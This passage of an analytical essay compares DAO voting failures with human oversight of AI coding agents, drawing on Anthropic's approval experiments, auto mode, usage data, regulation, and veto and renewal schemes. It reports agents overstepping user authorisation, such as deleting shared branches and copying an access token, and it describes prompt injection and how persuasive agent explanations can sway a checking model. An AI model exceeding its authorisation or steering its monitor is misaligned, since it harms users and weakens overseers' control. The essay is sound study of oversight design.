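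Many users let the agent run commands without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that exempted some commands from approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. About 62% of users had either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

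Token holders neglect a veto by doing nothing. When an AI agent needs approval to act, however, doing nothing halts its work, so an impatient overseer has a reason to remove the requirement. Overseers who remove it are disabling a veto that was meant to be permanent.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic's experiment tested whether people consider the commands they approve. A research vendor recruited and paid the testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

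The testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Auto mode, an AI model that reviews actions in the user's place, blocked 89% when Anthropic tested it on the same commands. The published totals imply the following breakdown.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed. If the testers and auto mode had both reviewed every command and either could block it, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who reviews the commands an automated checker lets through may therefore add very little, at least if they are as inattentive as these testers.

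The testers also rejected fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared. If testers who clicked through quickly saw more prompts, they would account for a disproportionate share of the late responses.

The result has other limits. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted files, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also sells Claude Code and published the figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval with auto mode. But even if the true rejection rate were three times as high as reported, testers would still have approved most of the dangerous commands.

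The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' experiment missed 30% of cancers during normal work, while the testers let through 86% of dangerous commands. The tasks aren't directly comparable, but the gap may exist partly because the radiologists' whole job was to look for cancers, while the testers were trying to finish a coding task that each permission prompt interrupted. Most people who supervise agents are in the testers' position, because they use the agent to get something else done.

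Anthropic's data on real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. The company examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data, and had an AI model grade the harm in each. Serious harm (deleting rows from a live database or worse) that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. But users choose their own settings, and people doing riskier work may prefer to approve each step, which would raise the figure for manual approval even if they reviewed carefully.

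Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts the main finding. Willison thinks asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely, although auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

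Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that users shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

If this is right, a falling number of approvals is a poor measure of neglect. Low turnout in a DAO could be a poor measure too, since a token holder may follow the DAO closely but vote only when a proposal looks bad. But some of the extra interruptions may simply replace rejections, because someone who has switched off approvals can no longer stop the agent by rejecting a command and has to interrupt it instead.

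In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users wanted to take the next step themselves, and others had changed their minds. Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the common reasons that Anthropic lists. These users were watching whether the work was going well, and a dangerous action can still advance the work.

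The most experienced users are also unusual. Anthropic's study, published in February 2026, followed users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent or had a bad accident with it probably stopped using it before then.

Watching becomes harder as agents work for longer. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Mackworth's volunteers, whose only task was to watch, were missing more signals within half an hour.

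People also step in less as an agent improves, which is sensible only as long as its errors stay rare. Anthropic's staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Besides Claude Code, Anthropic studied agents that other companies had built on its models. It found some form of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because the AI model that classified the records sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Complex tasks take more steps, and approving each one soon becomes impractical. So people may supervise complex tasks least closely, even though these are the hardest to follow.

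### What the law and companies ask for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, lending and policing. An overseer must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and halt it with a stop button or something similar. The Act also requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

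These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 is unusual in naming the testers' problem, automation bias, which is the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. It says overseers should be able to remain aware of this bias, but awareness alone may not help much. In Kunar and colleagues' experiments, signing a pledge to do their best didn't help people find cancers. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, the Act generally also requires two people to confirm a match separately, which is closer to the double reading of mammograms.

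Companies have concentrated on making sure that a person can stop the system. In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct intended to guide the development of its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The code requires models to accept being shut down and ranks human control above finishing a task (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). These rules govern the model's behaviour, and obeying an order to stop makes a model safer only if somebody gives that order.

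Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a related proposal on 10 October. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) summarises its seven principles. One is that an authorised person should always be able to pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task. Nadella calls this an "emergency brake", the term ENS also uses for its Security Council.

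Nadella wants companies to treat an AI model like an employee who has access to important systems and might make a mistake or come under an attacker's control. Companies already limit such employees' access and log what they do. He thinks a model's controls should likewise sit outside the model, every meaningful action should leave a record that people can read and nobody can alter, and no model should check its own work. These measures would make more of an agent's actions visible, but someone would still have to read the records.

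All 1,053 testers had the power to stop the dangerous command, and 910 didn't use it. A company can show an inspector a stop button and name the person in charge of it, but it is much harder to establish whether that person would press it in time. An organisation could meet a requirement for human control on paper without knowing this.

Anthropic advises governments against requiring people to approve every action, saying this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. The company benefits if its agents are interrupted less, but its experiment supports the advice. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

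This change makes the comparison with DAOs more relevant because it puts users in a position much closer to a token holder's. A user who once answered dozens of prompts a day now hears from the agent only occasionally and otherwise chooses whether to check on it.

### Who the overseers are

Many token holders are speculators who never intended to govern, and they can sell if they expect a bad decision. A company can employ and train overseers, make oversight part of their job and dismiss those who neglect it. Overseers may also be legally liable. This difference weakens the analogy, because people with a duty and a salary should participate more reliably than investors.

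But a salary and a duty mostly guarantee attendance rather than attention. The radiologists had both, and the testers were paid and knew that someone was evaluating their work. Liability may even encourage defensive approval, in which the overseer follows and documents the procedure without thinking about the action. Many people who supervise agents have no such duty. A hobbyist who lets an agent reorganise a folder of photographs has no training and answers to nobody.

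The hobbyist does, however, have the photographs to lose. This is another difference from DAOs, where voting power depends on wealth and a small holder can rarely change the result. An agent like Claude Code usually has one supervisor, who can block an action by refusing it. Rational abstention therefore can't explain why overseers approve without reading, at least in the form that applies to small token holders.

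A single overseer has a decisive vote but may still find, like a DAO voter with a tiny one, that reading is not worth the trouble. Suppose a programmer's time is worth $60 an hour and reading a command properly takes 20 seconds, which is about 33 cents of that time. A bad command would do $1,000 of damage. If one command in 10,000 is bad, reading each one saves 10 cents on average, even if the programmer always recognises a bad one. Reading is worth the time only if more than about one command in 3,000 is bad.

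The programmer's calculation goes wrong if the damage falls on somebody else. An agent that leaks a client's data may do little harm to the programmer and a great deal to the client. Neutron's voters were in the programmer's position, and the people who had deposited money in Astroport and Drop were in the client's.

The takeovers at BonkDAO and Neutron have no direct counterpart in a company that appoints its own overseers, because nobody can buy an overseer's post on an exchange. The costs and success rates of those takeovers therefore shouldn't be applied to AI agents.

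### What they have to check

A DAO typically puts a few proposals a month to a vote, while a busy agent may take thousands of actions a day. An overseer would need more than five and a half hours to read 1,000 commands at 20 seconds each. This volume makes an overseer's job harder than a token holder's, and the drop in the testers' performance after 50 prompts suggests that it could soon become a problem.

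Fewer requests don't guarantee more attention, though. Term Finance's depositors had only a handful of veto votes and ignored them all. People can miss a bad action because they see too many requests or because they see too few to get into the habit of looking, and fixing one problem may make the other worse.

Anthropic's data suggest that some requests matter much more than others. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer. An overseer who reviewed only those would see about eight of every 1,000 actions. Almost any payment on a blockchain would count as irreversible. Algithami notes that whoever controls an account's private key can spend its money, so an agent that holds the key needs no further authority to pay.

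Bad actions also have different causes in DAOs and AI agents. Thieves time their attacks on DAOs, as the buyer at BonkDAO did by waiting until the last day of voting. Most of the agent errors that Anthropic describes are accidents. Its incident log includes an agent that deleted shared branches of a software project because it misunderstood an instruction, and another that copied an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. The company's engineers attribute these to overeagerness, meaning the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. They say they don't currently see agents pursuing goals of their own in practice.

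Occasional checks catch accidents more easily than deliberate misbehavior, because accidents aren't timed to avoid inspection. If an agent keeps making the same mistake and an overseer inspects a random tenth of its actions, the overseer has a 90% chance of finding the mistake by the 22nd time it happens. That is good enough for a recurring bookkeeping error, but not for a mistake that destroys a database the first time.

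The calculation also assumes that an overseer who checks will recognise the mistake. The chance of catching a mistake on each repetition is the chance of checking multiplied by the chance of recognising it. If overseers recognised mistakes 13.6% of the time, as the testers did, the same 90% chance would take 169 repetitions.

Willison worries most about a deliberate threat, prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to an agent in a web page or document that the agent reads. This attacker is more like a DAO thief than an accidental error is. But anyone can look up a DAO's turnout before attacking it, while an outsider usually can't tell whether a particular user is reading the approval prompts. If most users of a popular agent approve nearly everything, the attacker may not need to know.

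Someone who supervises an AI agent is in a worse position than a token holder, because strangers are unlikely to catch what the supervisor misses. DAO actions are public, and this has saved some treasuries. For example, Binance's staff spotted a suspicious proposal in a DAO that wasn't theirs. An agent's actions are usually visible only to its user or employer.

Reading an agent's explanation of its actions is a poor substitute for checking the actions themselves. Nadella wants models to show their reasoning but accepts that nobody yet knows how to make what they write reliably faithful to it. When Anthropic's engineers designed auto mode, they hid the agent's own messages from the model that checks it, because a persuasive explanation might lead the checker to a bad decision. Showing the checker both those messages and the results of the agent's actions made it worse at catching overeager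 behaviour. A human overseer normally sees both, and Snapshot voters already tend to side with a proposal's author.

Software may be the easiest agent work to supervise, because people can test a program by running it. Anthropic cautions that in fields such as law, medicine or finance, checking the result may take considerable effort or as much expertise as producing it. If so, overseers in those fields may keep approving each step for longer, but they may also understand less of what they approve.

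Unlike DAO proposals, agents can ask for help. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it asked more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of these stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. At Indexed Finance, by contrast, a member had to notice the danger and alert the others. But an agent has no reason to ask about a mistake it hasn't detected, and Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments.

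### The case for and against the comparison

The best argument for the comparison is that oversight can fail even when most of the usual reasons for low turnout are absent. Token holders may not vote because their votes are tiny, because they expect others to act or because they never heard about the proposal. None of these reasons applied to Anthropic's testers. Each was alone, with the dangerous command on the screen and the work paused until they answered, and about six out of seven approved it. If people miss a plain warning under these conditions, a scheme that relies on them to check in occasionally and find the problem themselves has a worse chance of catching it.

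One argument against the comparison is that low turnout measures absence, while most of the evidence on AI agents concerns people who are present but not paying attention. The median DAO's 4.3% turnout is the share of tokens that people vote with, and the testers' 13.6% rejection rate is the share of dangerous commands that they stopped. A designer therefore can't use DAO turnout to predict how often a person supervising an AI agent will catch an error.

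The remedies differ for the same reason. Paying token holders to vote or encouraging them to delegate can bring in more votes, but the testers were already taking part. They needed fewer and clearer questions, or a reason to read them. The 39% rejection rate for plans is encouraging because users of the same product approve nearly every command.

The case against would be stronger if trained overseers with real responsibility did much better than the testers. They might, since almost all the direct evidence comes from one company and one kind of work. An experiment like Evans and colleagues' could test this by adding harmless imitations of dangerous actions to the normal workload of people whose job is to supervise agents and counting how many they stop.

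## Approval, objection or renewal when few overseers show up

Even well-trained overseers will sometimes be away or busy, so the rules must specify what happens when they don't respond. An approval requirement stops the action, an objection window lets it go ahead, and a renewal requirement lets the agent carry on until its authority runs out. These rules can be compared in one model at any level of overseer attention.

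### The same shortfall under two rules

Suppose n overseers each look at a given action with probability p, independently of one another. Those who look always judge correctly, and at least k of them must respond to have any effect. The chance that enough of them respond is the upper tail of a binomial distribution:

P(at least k respond) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i overseers out of n. The results below are for 100 overseers who each look 4% of the time, which is close to the median DAO's turnout.

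| Responses needed (k) | Enough overseers respond | Too few respond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 91.3% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 37.1% | 62.9% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 99.3% |

The last column shows the share of harmful actions that go ahead under an objection window, or the share of useful actions that don't go ahead under an approval requirement. Only four people look on average, so a rule that needs ten responses almost always ends in the default outcome.

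With the same k, the two rules fail equally often, so the choice between them depends on what each failure costs. Let h be the share of actions that are harmful, H the damage when one goes ahead, and G the loss when a useful action doesn't. The objection window is cheaper if

h × H < (1 − h) × G

Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and blocking a useful one costs $100. The objection window is cheaper as long as a harmful action does less than about $100,000 of damage. How much attention overseers pay doesn't change which option is cheaper, but it does affect the total cost. If a harmful action does $50,000 of damage, an objection window that needs five objections loses about $31 per action, and one that needs a single objection loses 84 cents.

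The assumption that overseers who look at an action judge it correctly is optimistic. Anthropic's testers approved about 86% of dangerous commands. If the 100 overseers did the same when they looked, requiring five approvals would stop 74% of harmful actions, while an objection window that required five objections would stop only about one in 4,000. Most of the difference comes from overseers who never turned up, and under the approval requirement their absence would also stop 63% of useful actions.

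Small panels have the same problem. If each of the charity's five trustees has a 30% chance of reading a message, at least two of them will object to a bad payment 47% of the time. At least three will approve the hall booking only 16% of the time, so the agent would lose the hall in about five cases out of six.

### Holidays and false alarms

Overseers' absences are correlated, because they take the same holidays and a broken alert system can leave all of them uninformed at once. If everyone is unreachable 5% of the time, the 98.3% chance of at least one objection falls to 93.4%, and adding overseers cannot raise it above 95%. An attacker who acts while everyone is away faces no objection. An approval requirement handles these gaps better, because actions wait until people return. Under an objection window, recruiting overseers in different countries, with separate alert systems, would help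 more than adding colleagues from the same office.

A low threshold also lets more mistaken objections block harmless actions. If one objection is enough and each of 100 overseers wrongly objects to 0.1% of harmless actions, about 9.5% of them will be blocked (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). Requiring two objections cuts this to under 0.5%, while the chance of stopping a harmful action falls only from 98% to 91%. That makes a second objection worth requiring to prevent honest mistakes, but two people who want to obstruct an agent can still agree to object together.

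### When approval freezes

Organisations often weaken an approval requirement that they cannot meet. Abracadabra did this in October 2026, when its quorum seems to have been unreachable, like those of 11 DAOs that Madhwal and colleagues studied.

Abracadabra's first closure vote drew just over 100 million votes, and the quorum was 3 billion. According to the second proposal, just over 1 billion tokens existed, in which case even full turnout couldn't have reached the quorum. Nobody could correct the quorum setting on Snapshot, because the former team members who held the administrator keys were unreachable. The second proposal therefore specified its own quorum of 300 million.

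Harrison reports that only two addresses voted. A wallet labelled as the project's treasury cast 296 million votes and the proposal's author cast 100 million, so neither could have met even the new quorum alone. The author had bought nearly all the tokens they voted with, mostly with money from the same treasury wallet. The proposal passed under its own terms, although Snapshot still displays it as rejected.

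The old quorum had probably become useless, so the project had a reason to change it. But the people who wanted the closure chose the new threshold, and they met it with the treasury's votes and money. The closure plan offered holders of the project's stablecoin four cents on the dollar, and they could vote only if they also owned the governance token.

A DAO could avoid this by deciding in advance what happens if it can't reach a quorum. For example, a stalled proposal could go to a month-long objection window in which a small share of holders could block it and treasury tokens couldn't be used to vote. An organisation that supervises an AI agent needs a similar rule. Otherwise, the person most impatient with the approval prompts may decide how to relax them, as many Claude Code users have done.

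### Lido's low threshold for objections

Lido had a milder version of the same problem and planned a fix. Lido's *Optimizing DAO Governance with Easy Track* explains that routine proposals often failed because too few people voted, not because anyone opposed them. The DAO had tried bundling small proposals into one vote, but a dispute over one item could then hold up the rest. Ordinary votes are still hard to pass. They need 50 million of Lido's LDO tokens to reach quorum and often exceed that by only a few million despite near-unanimous support, according to The Block's *Lido DAO votes to enable dual governance, giving stakers veto power*.

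Lido introduced Easy Track for routine proposals, which it calls "motions". A motion passes unless holders of 0.5% of all LDO object within 72 hours (Lido's *Guide to Easy Track*). That threshold, 5 million tokens, is a tenth of the quorum for an ordinary vote. A late objection still counts until someone enacts the motion, which anyone can do after the deadline.

Few large DAOs let proposals pass by default. In *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) examined 48 DAOs with large treasuries on Ethereum and found that only Lido and Frax, a stablecoin project, did so. They argue that only trusted people should be able to submit such proposals, because an attacker could otherwise wear members down with a stream of harmful ones.

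Easy Track follows this rule. Each type of motion has its own authorised accounts, and a company that runs Lido's computers can ask to raise only its own limit. At most 20 motions can be active at once, up from 12 in the original design. Even so, a queue that stayed full all year would produce about 2,400 motions, more than most volunteers would read.

Motion 309 opened for objections on 30 January 2023 and closed three days later without any, and someone put it into effect within half an hour of the deadline (Lido (2023)). Routine motions give people so little to oppose that even a long run without objections couldn't show whether silence meant consent. A better test would be to plant a harmless but plainly improper motion and see whether anyone objects.

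Until Lido runs one, the limits on what a motion can do matter at least as much as the chance of an objection. But members can raise those limits. The Lido Alliance BORG Foundation's *Increase Lido Alliance BORG Operational Easy Track Limits to align with EGG* asked them to raise the ceiling on transfers to its account from $250,000 per three months to $5 million per six months, and they agreed. The foundation pointed out that members had already approved its annual funding and that the change added nothing to the budget. Still, ten times as much money can now move over six months if nobody objects, and the objection threshold hasn't changed.

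The speed of motions creates another risk. A proposal to lengthen Lido's ordinary votes, published on the voting site Goverland, acknowledged that a motion started up to two days after such a vote began could take effect before the vote ended. So a committee could act while members were still deciding whether to forbid the action, unless 0.5% objected in time. For emergencies, Lido's *LIP-3* proposed letting any two of four developers pause Easy Track and requiring an ordinary vote to restart it.

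### Optimism's high threshold

Optimism, which runs an optimistic rollup, chose a much higher threshold for a veto. Stopping a proposal that passes by default takes 20% of delegated tokens. The Optimism Collective's *Operating Manual v1.0.1* sets a quorum of 30% of delegated tokens for ordinary votes by token holders, most of which also need 51% of the yes and no votes. An ordinary proposal can therefore pass with about 15% of delegated tokens, which is less than a veto requires.

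| | Needed to pass an ordinary proposal | Needed to block one that passes by default |
|---|---|---|
| Lido | 5% of all tokens | 0.5% of all tokens |
| Optimism | About 15% of delegated tokens | 20% of delegated tokens |

The manual also gave a veto over software upgrades to four groups: token holders, users, app developers and the operators of related blockchains. No group could veto an upgrade alone. Two groups could do so if 17% of each objected, three if 14% of each did, and all four if 11% of each did. After a veto, the proposer could resubmit the upgrade, and each threshold rose by six percentage points. Optimism wanted to encourage compromise and prevent gridlock, but the rule also meant that a proposer could make opponents recruit more people each time just by resubmitting the upgrade.

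In November 2026, Agora, the company behind Optimism's voting site, listed 24 proposals of the kind that pass by default. Sixteen showed no opposition. The most opposed, a plan for funding developer tools, had 5.1% of eligible votes against it, about a quarter of the share needed for a veto.

Optimism's delegates sometimes object. In an ordinary vote on the same site, a plan to redirect tokens set aside for users drew 10.9 million votes against and 18 million for. The lack of objections to maintenance upgrades may therefore mean that they rarely upset anyone. This can't be confirmed from the record, because under the Optimism Foundation's *Governor Upgrade Proposal*, members were to vote only if they wanted a veto.

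A percentage threshold also makes the chance of a veto fall sharply as delegates pay less attention. Suppose 100 delegates have equal votes and 20 must object. If each has a 30% chance of noticing a harmful upgrade, they will stop it 99% of the time. If that chance falls to 20%, they will stop it 54% of the time, and at 10% only once in 500 times. The drop is steeper with more delegates, because the share who notice varies less around its average.

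Optimism may be getting closer to the point where turnout is too low to reach its veto threshold. Later ordinary proposals on Agora's list drew roughly 22 to 24 million votes, while many earlier ones drew over 50 million. The threshold doesn't fall with turnout, because tokens still count as eligible when their delegate has stopped voting.

In *Governance Update #12*, the Optimism Foundation suspended the house that represented users, apps and chains, where participation was "low and decreasing". It suggested that these groups might need a vote less now that they had more freedom to decline upgrades or run their own systems. One member replied that the house had counterbalanced large token holders. Members also voted to dissolve the expert board that had approved upgrades before the veto period. The latest upgrades on Agora's list are subject only to a veto by token holders.

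The manual requires a vote only to remove a type of proposal. The Foundation can therefore add new types without a vote, which could move more decisions to approval by default.

### Thresholds and deadlines that adjust

Some systems try to make up for missing voters. When the blockchain Polkadot launched its voting system in 2020, it tied the required majority to turnout. If Y is the number of votes for a public proposal, N the votes against, T the total cast and E the total that could be cast, the proposal passed when

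N/√T < Y/√E

At full turnout, the formula required a simple majority. At 4% turnout, supporters needed more than five times as many votes as opponents, or 83% of those cast. For proposals that Polkadot's elected council backed unanimously, the formula swapped T and E, so at the same turnout opponents needed five times as many votes as supporters to block them. Low turnout could therefore make a proposal harder or easier to pass, depending on who proposed it.

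The version for public proposals gives the few who turn up a lot of leverage. At BonkDAO, it would have let opponents block the theft with about 93 billion votes instead of more than 882 billion, but they cast only 0.7 billion. If nobody votes against a proposal, a single vote in favour passes it, whatever the turnout.

In 2023 Polkadot replaced this system with one that required less support the longer a proposal stayed open. For the most powerful kind of proposal, the support required started at half of all tokens and fell towards zero over 28 days. An unpopular or little-noticed proposal therefore had to stay open longer, which gave opponents more time to find it.

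Pahari and colleagues found that three other DAOs, Angle, Origin and Frax, extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches quorum near the end, and that Lido accepts only "no" votes on the last day of an ordinary vote. Either rule would have given BonkDAO's members more time to react to the last-day votes.

Pahari and colleagues describe how members of Maker, a lending service, leave their votes on a proposal, and a new proposal takes effect only when it has more votes than the current leader. Someone who voted for the existing rules a year ago and then lost interest still helps to defend them. This helps prevent a sudden takeover but makes necessary changes harder, because inattentive members have to move their votes.

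### When one watcher is enough

Optimistic rollups need only one honest objector. Anyone who finds a false result can challenge it during a period that usually lasts about a week. The period is long partly because an attacker might try to keep the challenge off the blockchain. Needing only one objector is the best case in the binomial model (k = 1), where 100 watchers who each look 4% of the time catch 98% of false results.

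A low threshold for objections normally leads to many wrongful vetoes, but a challenge to a rollup doesn't veto anything by itself. It starts a dispute in which the two sides narrow their disagreement to a single step of the calculation, and a program on the main blockchain checks that step. Both sides post a bond, and the loser forfeits theirs. A mistaken or malicious challenger can delay a correct result but can't overturn it.

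Bonds suit some questions better than others. Suppose an objector loses B for being wrong and gains R for being right. Someone who cares only about the money will object if the chance of being right is greater than

B/(B + R)

With a $900 bond and a $100 reward, an objector has to be more than 90% sure of winning to expect a profit. In a rollup, anyone can reach that level of confidence by repeating the calculation, which makes them practically certain. But a trustee who thinks an agent's payment looks odd may be only 30% sure that it's wrong, and a bond large enough to deter nuisance objections would also deter the trustee.

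So this design could work when a program can check an agent's action, for example by confirming that an invoice matches a signed contract. A program can't check whether the charity should hire the hall at all, because that question has no single right answer. The design also needs at least one honest watcher to do the checking, and the verifier's dilemma gives everyone a reason to leave it to others.

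### Authority that runs out

Under a renewal requirement, neglect eventually stops the agent, even if it has done nothing wrong. If at least five of the 100 overseers must renew an agent's authority each quarter, and each takes part 4% of the time, the agent has a 37% chance of being renewed each quarter and about a 2% chance of being renewed four times in a row. If one signature is enough, the chance of four renewals in a row rises to 93%, but a single careless person can keep the agent running.

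The interval between renewals matters too, because an agent that goes wrong at a random moment has, on average, half the interval left before anyone must reconsider its authority. That is about six weeks with quarterly renewals and three and a half days with weekly ones. But with weekly renewals, overseers face the same question 52 times a year and may stop thinking about it.

Voters can make real decisions when renewals are infrequent. Agora's list includes four yes-or-no renewal votes at Optimism, and members rejected one. They voted 29.8 million to 17 million against continuing a council that enforced the code of conduct, then accepted a second version by 33.4 million to 7.7 million. Like the ENS members who refused to renew their Security Council, they were judging a specific body and voted on it only occasionally.

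Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposes a renewal requirement on a much larger scale in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025). He first recommends making people legally liable for harm from AI. If liability weren't enough, industrial AI hardware could contain a chip that lets it keep running only if it receives a signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties.

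The signatures would apply to every device at once, so the bodies couldn't let one company's machines run while stopping another's. Buterin prefers this to a legal shutdown order, because governments could exempt their armed forces from it. The aim is to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two if AI starts acting in ways that risk a catastrophe.

All three bodies would have to sign every week to keep things running, so a single late signature would cause an accidental worldwide halt. If each signature had a 99.9% chance of arriving on time, the chance of at least one such halt in a year would be about 14% (1 − 0.999¹⁵⁶). Keeping that chance to 1% would require missing fewer than one signature in 15,000. Chips that tolerated a few missed weeks would make accidental halts rarer, but they would delay a deliberate stop by just as long.

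The bodies would therefore have a strong reason to automate their signatures. Once they did, renewal would go through even if nobody responded, and stopping it would depend on someone remembering to intervene.

Even if people signed by hand, signing would probably become routine, because nearly every week they would have no reason to refuse. The all-or-nothing rule prevents favouritism, but it also means that a refusal would shut down hospital systems and weather forecasts along with whatever had caused the alarm. Buterin's proposal doesn't require the bodies to examine anything before they sign.

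Routine signing wouldn't defeat the proposal, though, because Buterin wants the hardware to keep running in ordinary weeks. The bodies need to refuse only in a crisis, and a refusal by any one of the three would stop the hardware. If each had an independent 50% chance of recognising the danger and refusing, the chance that at least one would refuse is 87.5%. But the same rule means that a government that gained control of one body could threaten to shut down the world's AI hardware unless its demands were met.

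Buterin sees the scheme as a way to gain time, since within about five years a laptop may be able to do what takes a supercomputer today. In the meantime, the bodies could have computers send the weekly signature automatically and hold a public vote once or twice a year on whether the computers should continue. People would then vote rarely enough to debate the question each time, but they would still need someone to warn them about a danger that arose between votes.

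## Standing councils and automated monitors

DAOs that can't rely on their members to notice danger often appoint a standing council, use software to watch for suspicious proposals, or do both. The software does the watching, but someone still has to act on what it finds.

### Who can step in, and with what power

ENS set up its Security Council in 2024. According to alextnetto.eth's *[EP 5.13] [Executable] Security Council*, the treasury was growing while the share of delegated tokens fell, so an attacker might have been able to buy control for less than the treasury was worth. As a stopgap, ENS had assigned 3.8 million votes to a contract that could only vote against proposals, but an attack could still have returned up to three times its cost.

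Arbitrum, which runs optimistic rollups, gives its council far more power. Under Arbitrum DAO's *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO*, nine of the 12 members can install any software upgrade immediately in a security emergency, while an ordinary upgrade takes at least 42 days. The council must then publish a report justifying its emergency action. According to Arbitrum DAO's *Security Council*, voters lengthened members' terms from one year to two in August 2026, which halved the number of elections they have to follow.

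| | ENS | Arbitrum |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 8 | 12 |
| Signatures needed | 5 | 9 |
| Main emergency power | Cancel a queued proposal | Upgrade software or take other necessary action |
| When it can act | During the two-day timelock | At any time, with no delay |
| Members' terms | Two years | Two years, with half the seats up for election each year |
| End of the power | July 2028, unless the DAO extends it | When the DAO votes to remove it |

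Aave calls its emergency body a guardian. In 2024 it split the job between two groups of nine people, one that can pause its markets and one that can cancel governance proposals. Each group needs five signatures to act.

Councils also differ in what they ask of members. Arbitrum's guidance, *Security Council Members*, calls for people willing to get up at 3 a.m. for a drill and warns against those who only want the pay. Everclear, a service for moving assets between blockchains, approved ministro.seedlatam.eth's *Executable EGP 19*. The proposal cut Everclear's council from 12 members to nine, introduced monthly pay and required every member to be able to read code.

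The ENS plan, *[Draft] [Social] Proposal for a New Security Council*, mentions no pay and asks candidates for either an 80% voting record over the past year or relevant professional experience. One candidate, the security company zeroShadow, offered a 24-hour operations centre but didn't win a seat.

### The freeze at Arbitrum

On 18 April 2026, a thief took about $292 million from Kelp DAO, a service that lets people use staked ether to secure several systems at once. Some of the money ended up on Arbitrum. The council froze 30,766 ether there, worth about $71.1 million, or about a quarter of the loss, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026).

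According to *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council did this in a single step. It replaced the contract that carries messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum with a version that could send a transaction in someone else's name, used that version to move the thief's ether to a frozen address, and restored the original contract. Arbitrum contributors wrote the code, and the council checked it before signing. Releasing the ether requires a further decision by Arbitrum's governance.

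The council's post dates the freeze to the evening of 21 April, US Eastern time, but The Block had reported it shortly after midnight that morning. The council must therefore have acted on 20 April, the date Miller (2026) gives in *Arbitrum Security Council Freezes Funds After KelpDAO Exploit*.

One reply to the post suggested that a response within hours would show the arrangement worked well, while one that took days would be a reason to revisit the signing threshold or the monitoring. Two days is a poor result by that standard, but it isn't clear how long the money had been on Arbitrum, and the council may have needed time to be sure whose it was. ForkLog's *Arbitrum freezes 30,766 ETH amid probe into Kelp hack* quotes Arbitrum as saying that the police helped identify the thief.

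Kelp's own emergency stop helped prevent a larger loss than the council recovered. Value The Markets' *KelpDAO and LayerZero Dispute Over $292 Million Exploit* cites the analysis firm Chainalysis, which found that Kelp's quick pause of its contracts helped prevent a second theft of $95 million. Aave froze the affected markets too, but by then the thief had used the stolen tokens to borrow about $236 million from lending services.

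Whether Arbitrum's council overreached is debatable. The constitution reserves emergency action for a "true security emergency", such as a flaw that could compromise the chain, but Arbitrum itself was working normally. Most people who replied to the post welcomed the rescue, but several asked for published criteria. One of them, Robby Greenfield, pointed out that nothing stops the council from impersonating users for purposes other than recovering stolen money.

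### Why a power to cancel is safer

Nine hostile or deceived signers at Arbitrum could do to any user what the council did to the thief, while five hostile signers at ENS could do no more than block proposals until their power expired.

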